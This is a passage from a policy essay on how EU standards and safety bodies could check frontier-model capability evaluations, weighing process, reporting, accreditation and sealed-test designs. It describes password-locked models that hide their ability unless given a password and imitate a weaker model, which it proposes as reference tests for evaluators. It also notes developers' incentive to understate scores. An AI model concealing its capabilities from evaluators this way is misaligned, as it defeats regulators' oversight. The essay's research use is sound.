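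A committee therefore can't include working attack prompts or unused test questions in a standard, and a developer that contributed its private harness would be giving it to competitors. Token budgets and scoring rules are much safer to publish.

Drafters could try to put the sensitive material in a separate document. The Commission's mandate for the stone standard let them either include test methods or refer to another standard that contained them. The sulphur test is in another standard, but that standard wasn't secret. The Court reasoned that people look at a standard's provisions to establish whether a product has the presumption, which they could not do if the decisive provisions were hidden. Secrecy is easier to defend for exam questions than for a rule that companies have to follow. A published standard could specify who sets the exam, who has to take it and what counts as a pass.

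The mandate also generally allowed only one test method for each property of the stone. Two were acceptable if drafters knew or could work out how their results correlated. Frontier evaluation is far from meeting that condition. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, there was no fixed way to convert scores from one harness to another, because the gain differed from model to model.

### How the Commission would assess the text

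For the stone standard, the Commission approved a work programme, received annual reports with the latest drafts, and had to confirm that the final drafts complied with its mandate. The current law, Regulation 1025/2012, is similar. The Commission and the European standards bodies assess whether a standard complies with the Commission's request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object. In many product areas, the Commission also pays outside consultants to review drafts.

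Most of this is comparing one text with another. If the Commission asked for state-of-the-art elicitation, a draft that required it would match the request. Reviewers could approve that draft without learning whether evaluators who followed it would find out what a model can do.

A trial would be more informative. The Commission could give five teams the draft and the same open-weight model, then compare their scores. If the scores ranged from 30% to 70%, the draft would need more work, however well it matched the request. The trial might take a few weeks, compared with years for drafting.

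It is less clear who could run and interpret the trial. The AI Office has some technical staff, and Article 68 of the AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whose tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models. Either could call on METR, Apollo Research or AISI. But so few people have the expertise that some of those involved in the trial would probably have helped to write the draft, and they would be judging their own work. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation among the topics of the reform. Such a centre would help here only if it hired people who had tested frontier models.

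### Five designs compared

The designs differ in who needs to understand the methods. A committee may be able to write a rule without understanding them, but then whoever applies the rule needs to understand them.

| Design | Could drafters write it without seeing the methods? | Could a checker verify compliance? | Could a weak evaluator pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process standard | Mostly, from published guidance | Yes, given full logs | Yes |
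| Reporting standard | Yes | Completeness easily, accuracy only with logs | Yes, though a skilled reader might notice |
| Accreditation with proficiency tests | Yes, but specialists must build the tests | Yes, by comparing results with a known answer | Less easily, if the tests are varied and recent |
| Sealed tests held by a trusted body | Yes, but the body needs the skill | Yes, because the body runs the tests | The developer's could not, but the body's own might be weak |
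| Rules made outside the committee | Only if the rules take one of the forms above | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

### Prescribing steps

A process standard lists the steps of an evaluation and leaves much of their content to the evaluator. JTC 21 could write one now from the institutes' guidance. A checker could then use the logs to confirm that the evaluator kept the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for scoring, read the failed runs and recorded any discarded prompts.

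A developer that chose which logs to hand over could hide a skipped step, so it helps if the checker works inside the company and can ask about runs missing from the logs. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot of this arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. But even accurate and complete logs show only that the evaluator took each step, not that it took them well.

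*The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Cofone, 2026, in Just Security) proposes that AI rules should let a regulator compare what a provider did with something other than the provider's own choices. Many process standards would also fail this test. For example, if a standard tells a provider's evaluators to choose a sensible stopping point, write it down and keep to it, the regulator can check only whether they kept to a stopping point that the provider chose.

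Cofone writes about high-risk AI systems, for which the law sets general requirements but the standards meant to explain them are late. Providers therefore have to decide for themselves what is good enough. Their documents may then be the only detailed account of compliance, so courts and regulators are likely to rely on them when something goes wrong. Cofone's example of the danger is the Dutch tax administration, which used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. There was no published standard for an acceptable error rate, so there was no outside measure to force an earlier correction.

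Providers of frontier models don't have quite so much freedom. The Commission can test a model itself, and outsiders sometimes publish results that differ from the developer's, as Irregular did with Astra. Cofone also accepts that a court may reject measures that providers write for themselves. Still, OpenAI wrote the threshold that Astra crossed, ran the tests and judged the results, which is close to the pattern Cofone describes.

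Cofone proposes that engineers and lawyers draft rules together, because each profession writes texts that the other can't easily apply. Joint drafting could make the vague wording of OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold more precise. It would help less with a stopping rule, because engineers haven't agreed on one among themselves.

### Prescribing reports

A reporting standard requires evaluators to disclose what they did but doesn't prescribe their methods. Its drafters need to know which details can change a result, and published experiments on elicitation already cover many of these.

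OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what reports on frontier models increasingly need to disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks that evaluators made on the results. Since a leading developer has published this list, developers would struggle to argue that trade secrecy rules out a reporting standard. They could still disagree about how much detail it should require, because "we tuned the prompts" and a log of 40 failed prompts both describe an elicitation method.

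Full reports could also stay confidential. The 2024 ruling opened the standards themselves to the public, but it doesn't follow that every report a company writes under a standard must be public. A company could send the full report to the AI Office and publish a shorter one. The standard would contain only the report's headings, which are harmless to publish.

A checker can easily see that a heading in the report has been left empty, but needs the logs to know whether an entry is true. A weak evaluator can comply by honestly reporting weak work, though the report would then include details that warn an experienced reader. If the evaluator had tried three prompts and the score was still rising, that reader would treat the result as a lower bound, but an inexperienced official might approve the report because the form was complete.

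### The evaluator who finds 30%

Suppose a law requires stricter safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of 100 hacking tasks. An evaluator tunes the prompts on separate tasks, tests the model on the 100 tasks, reads the failures and keeps every log. The evaluator reports a score of 30% and correctly states that chance could account for about 9 percentage points either way.

A more skilled team tests the same model with the same token budget. It notices that the harness cuts off long outputs, fixes this, gives the model a better way to plan, and gets 70%. The first evaluator's margin of error covered only chance. The usual statistical formulas can't account for poor technique, because they treat the harness as fixed.

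The first evaluator has complied with both the process and reporting standards, yet the model goes without safeguards it should have. A regulator that received only the first report would have no reason to doubt it, and could rarely afford a second team for every test.

A reference model could expose the problem beforehand, and one way to make it is to follow the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built. Suppose a testing body trains a model that solves 70 of the 100 tasks when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a weaker model that solves 30. The body gives evaluators the model without the password and asks them to find out how much it can do. Our evaluator again reports 30%, which is the score of the weaker model being imitated.

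Proficiency tests often express such a result as a z-score, which is the error divided by the spread that the testing body considers acceptable among competent participants. If the acceptable spread is 10 points,

z = (30 − 70) / 10 = −4.

Laboratories conventionally treat a score above 3 or below −3 as unsatisfactory. The regulator would learn that this evaluator can miss more than half of what a model can do, but could not correct the evaluator's earlier reports by multiplying them by 70/30, because the shortfall will vary with the model and the tasks.

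One locked model isn't enough to judge an evaluator. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often unlocked the models in the original experiments, so an evaluator could learn that technique and still build poor harnesses. The testing body would also need an ordinary open-weight model that several expert teams had studied closely. The "known" answer for that model would be the best score anyone had achieved, and the body would have to raise it if another team later scored higher. A third reference model could have some of the test answers in its training data, to catch evaluators who report too high a score.

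The number of tasks matters too. If a model can solve 70% of tasks, an evaluator who elicits its full ability would still see it solve 5 or fewer out of 10 about 15% of the time by chance. Proficiency tests with few tasks can therefore catch only large errors. This is a problem for long simulated attacks, where an evaluator may be able to run only ten attempts.

### Accrediting evaluators

Other fields already use proficiency tests to accredit laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires impartiality, competent staff, valid methods and estimates of uncertainty, and accreditation bodies send assessors to check. Laboratories must also compare their results with other laboratories' where they can, for example through proficiency tests. ISO/IEC 17043 requires the organisations that run those tests, among other things, to ensure that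 participants receive equivalent samples and to explain how they determined the right answer.

Part of this is easier with AI models than with physical samples, because copies of a model's weights are identical, while two bottles of river water may differ. A model hosted by a company can change during the test, so the testing body would do better to distribute the weights.

JTC 21 could refer to both standards without knowing how anyone elicits a model's abilities. American employment law provides a precedent for checking a test without prescribing it. The 1978 federal guidelines that Cofone discusses set out how employers should measure pass rates by group, what difference counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a hiring test predicts performance at work, but they let employers choose the test. Such rules can age, though. The guidelines were written with paper-and-pencil tests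 in mind and don't squarely fit the AI hiring tools that employers use now.

A proficiency test for frontier evaluation would go out of date much faster. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about sixfold in a year. By the end of the year, an evaluator who passed an annual test could be working on tasks far longer than any in it. The testing body would have to issue new reference models several times a year, and it's possible that nobody would yet know the right answers for the longest tasks.

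Evaluators also have a reason to put more effort into the exam than into ordinary work. They could give a reference model to their best staff for a month, then give a paying client's model to a junior colleague for four days. Laboratories have the same incentive when they are tested, so testing bodies sometimes disguise the sample as a routine job. A disguised model would have to look like a plausible new release, which is difficult but probably possible with a fine-tuned open-weight model.

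Accreditation also needs assessors who understand the work, and they would come from the same small group as the evaluators. The checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC is a legal obstacle too, because it favours requirements about the product over requirements about a company's competence. The Commission could deal with this by explicitly asking for a standard on evaluators in its request.

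California has considered a lighter form of approval. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for two bills that had passed the state's legislature by September 2026. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI would prefer federal rules with consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. A register can exclude an auditor with a conflict of interest, but it would have excluded our evaluator only if the qualifications had included a test of skill.

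### Sealed tests

A trusted body could instead write tests for dangerous capabilities, keep them secret and run them on every new model. The published standard would cover who holds the tests, how often the holder replaces the tasks, and what happens to a model that reaches the threshold. The standard's drafters wouldn't need to see the tasks, so the text wouldn't have to include hazardous details or the developers' methods.

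The body would run the tests itself, so it would know whether a developer had submitted its model. A weak evaluator at the body could distort the results for every model, while one at a developer would no longer matter much. If the body used one simple harness for all models, it could badly understate what some of them can do, as ARC Prize's standard harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The body could let developers bring their own harnesses, but their incentives would differ from those on a public leaderboard. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3. On a dangerous capability test, a low score means an earlier release and fewer duties, so a developer might bring a harness that was only adequate. It would be safer for the body to test each model with both the developer's harness and its own, and use the higher score.

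Keeping the tasks secret is hard when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer's logs record each question. The body could run the model in its own secure facility, but developers might worry that their weights would be stolen. Double-blind testing, which *The Singapore Consensus* describes, would address both concerns. Without something like it, the body should treat any task it has used as exposed and write new ones. Newcomers could practice on retired tasks once the risk of misuse was low enough.

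A developer that fails a secret test will want to know why, and may challenge the result in court. The body could let a second institute inspect the tasks and logs on the developer's behalf. It would need such a procedure from the start, because a decision that nobody outside the body can examine would be hard to defend.

AISI and CAISI are the obvious models for such a body. OpenAI says their work on frontier capabilities and biological safeguards led to concrete improvements in its systems. But both belong to governments outside the EU, and a White House request has already interrupted AISI's access to new models. A test that European law depended on would need a European equivalent, or at least a European body with copies of the tasks and people who could run them.

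### Rules made outside the committee

The Commission can act without waiting for JTC 21, by revising the Code of Practice or, under certain conditions, writing common specifications itself. Its October 2026 proposal would clarify the use of common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", EUbusiness reports. The proposal would also allow more use of technical specifications from other organisations, subject to conditions and safeguards, and let companies use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard is being prepared. Other standards organisations could contribute where needs are urgent or highly specialised, which describes frontier evaluation well.

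These routes could bring people who know the methods closer to the drafting, but they don't produce a sixth kind of rule. A common specification that requires adequate elicitation would let our 30% evaluator pass, just as a harmonised standard with the same wording would. A common specification would also be an act of EU law that anyone can read, so the Commission couldn't use it to hide a test.

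Safety institutes are one possible source of outside specifications. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argues that they suit the work because they combine technical expertise with government backing, already cooperate internationally and can bring a country's AI community together. Fort compares three possible groups by how quickly they could respond to change, how legitimate their standards would be and how much expertise they would have:

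| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the EU, Britain and the US | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, like the AI committee of the international bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

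These ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements, but the institutes' later work mostly supports those for the first group. Their network finished its guidance on automated evaluation about six months after CAISI released the draft on which it builds. However, the guidance lacked a stopping rule, so the institutes had not filled the hardest gap despite their expertise and speed. The low rating for legitimacy matters more in Europe, where the text could carry a presumption of conformity. British and American officials would help write rules for companies in the EU, where voters cannot remove those officials or their governments. The institutes could avoid most of this objection by supplying reference models and trial results and leaving European bodies to adopt the rules.

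In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on global standards for frontier models, and suggested running it through CAISI, national industry bodies and the network of safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three areas the standards could cover: how far AI is automating AI research, when humans must review that research, and how companies classify and report incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports, citing an official, that OpenAI wants the incident standards to cover pre-release tests as well as real-world events.

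OpenAI argues that the risks cross borders and that countries can share technical standards without giving up authority, as they do in aviation. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them. This makes agreement easier but leaves open what happens to a company that ignores the standards. The three areas don't include how to elicit dangerous capabilities, so the proposal would do little about the gap between 30% and 70%.

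The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for American regulation, published in June, for relying on measurements that don't exist. It pointed out that even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be measuring. It also doubted that people would soon agree on what a "critical safety incident" is. Four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the country still had no settled definition of the incidents the law covered.

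OpenAI can answer that the companies have much of the knowledge, so a method written without them might be worse. Lehane also writes that industry standards should complement mandatory rules and democratic oversight, and that public standards and independent verification would replace the rules that frontier laboratories now largely set for themselves. This answers the charge that OpenAI wants only self-regulation, but the companies would still have a conflict of interest in choosing the measure. An outside trial with a reference model would remove that conflict, because a method that the companies had made too lenient would miss abilities that the testing body knew the model had.

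OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies would model it on FINRA, which oversees American brokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA also runs qualifying exams for brokers, so a similar body could examine evaluators. It would need independent examiners, since its members would be paying for the exam and employing many of the candidates.

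Abdu and Jacobs discuss another possibility, evaluations that are presented as standards. If customers and regulators came to treat ExploitBench as the accepted measure of hacking ability, its makers would have decided what counts as dangerous without the public consultation required of a standards body. Developers could then train their models or adjust their harnesses to suit that one test. A shared benchmark partly meets Cofone's demand for a measure that the provider didn't choose. But two evaluators could still get 30% and 70% on it, so a regulator that adopted the benchmark would also need a way to check who was running it.

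The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on the October proposal before any of its new routes can be used. Until then, the Commission would have to rely on the AI Act as it stands. It could start by requesting a standard for evaluators and commissioning the first reference models at the same time, so that the committee would have trial results when it began drafting.
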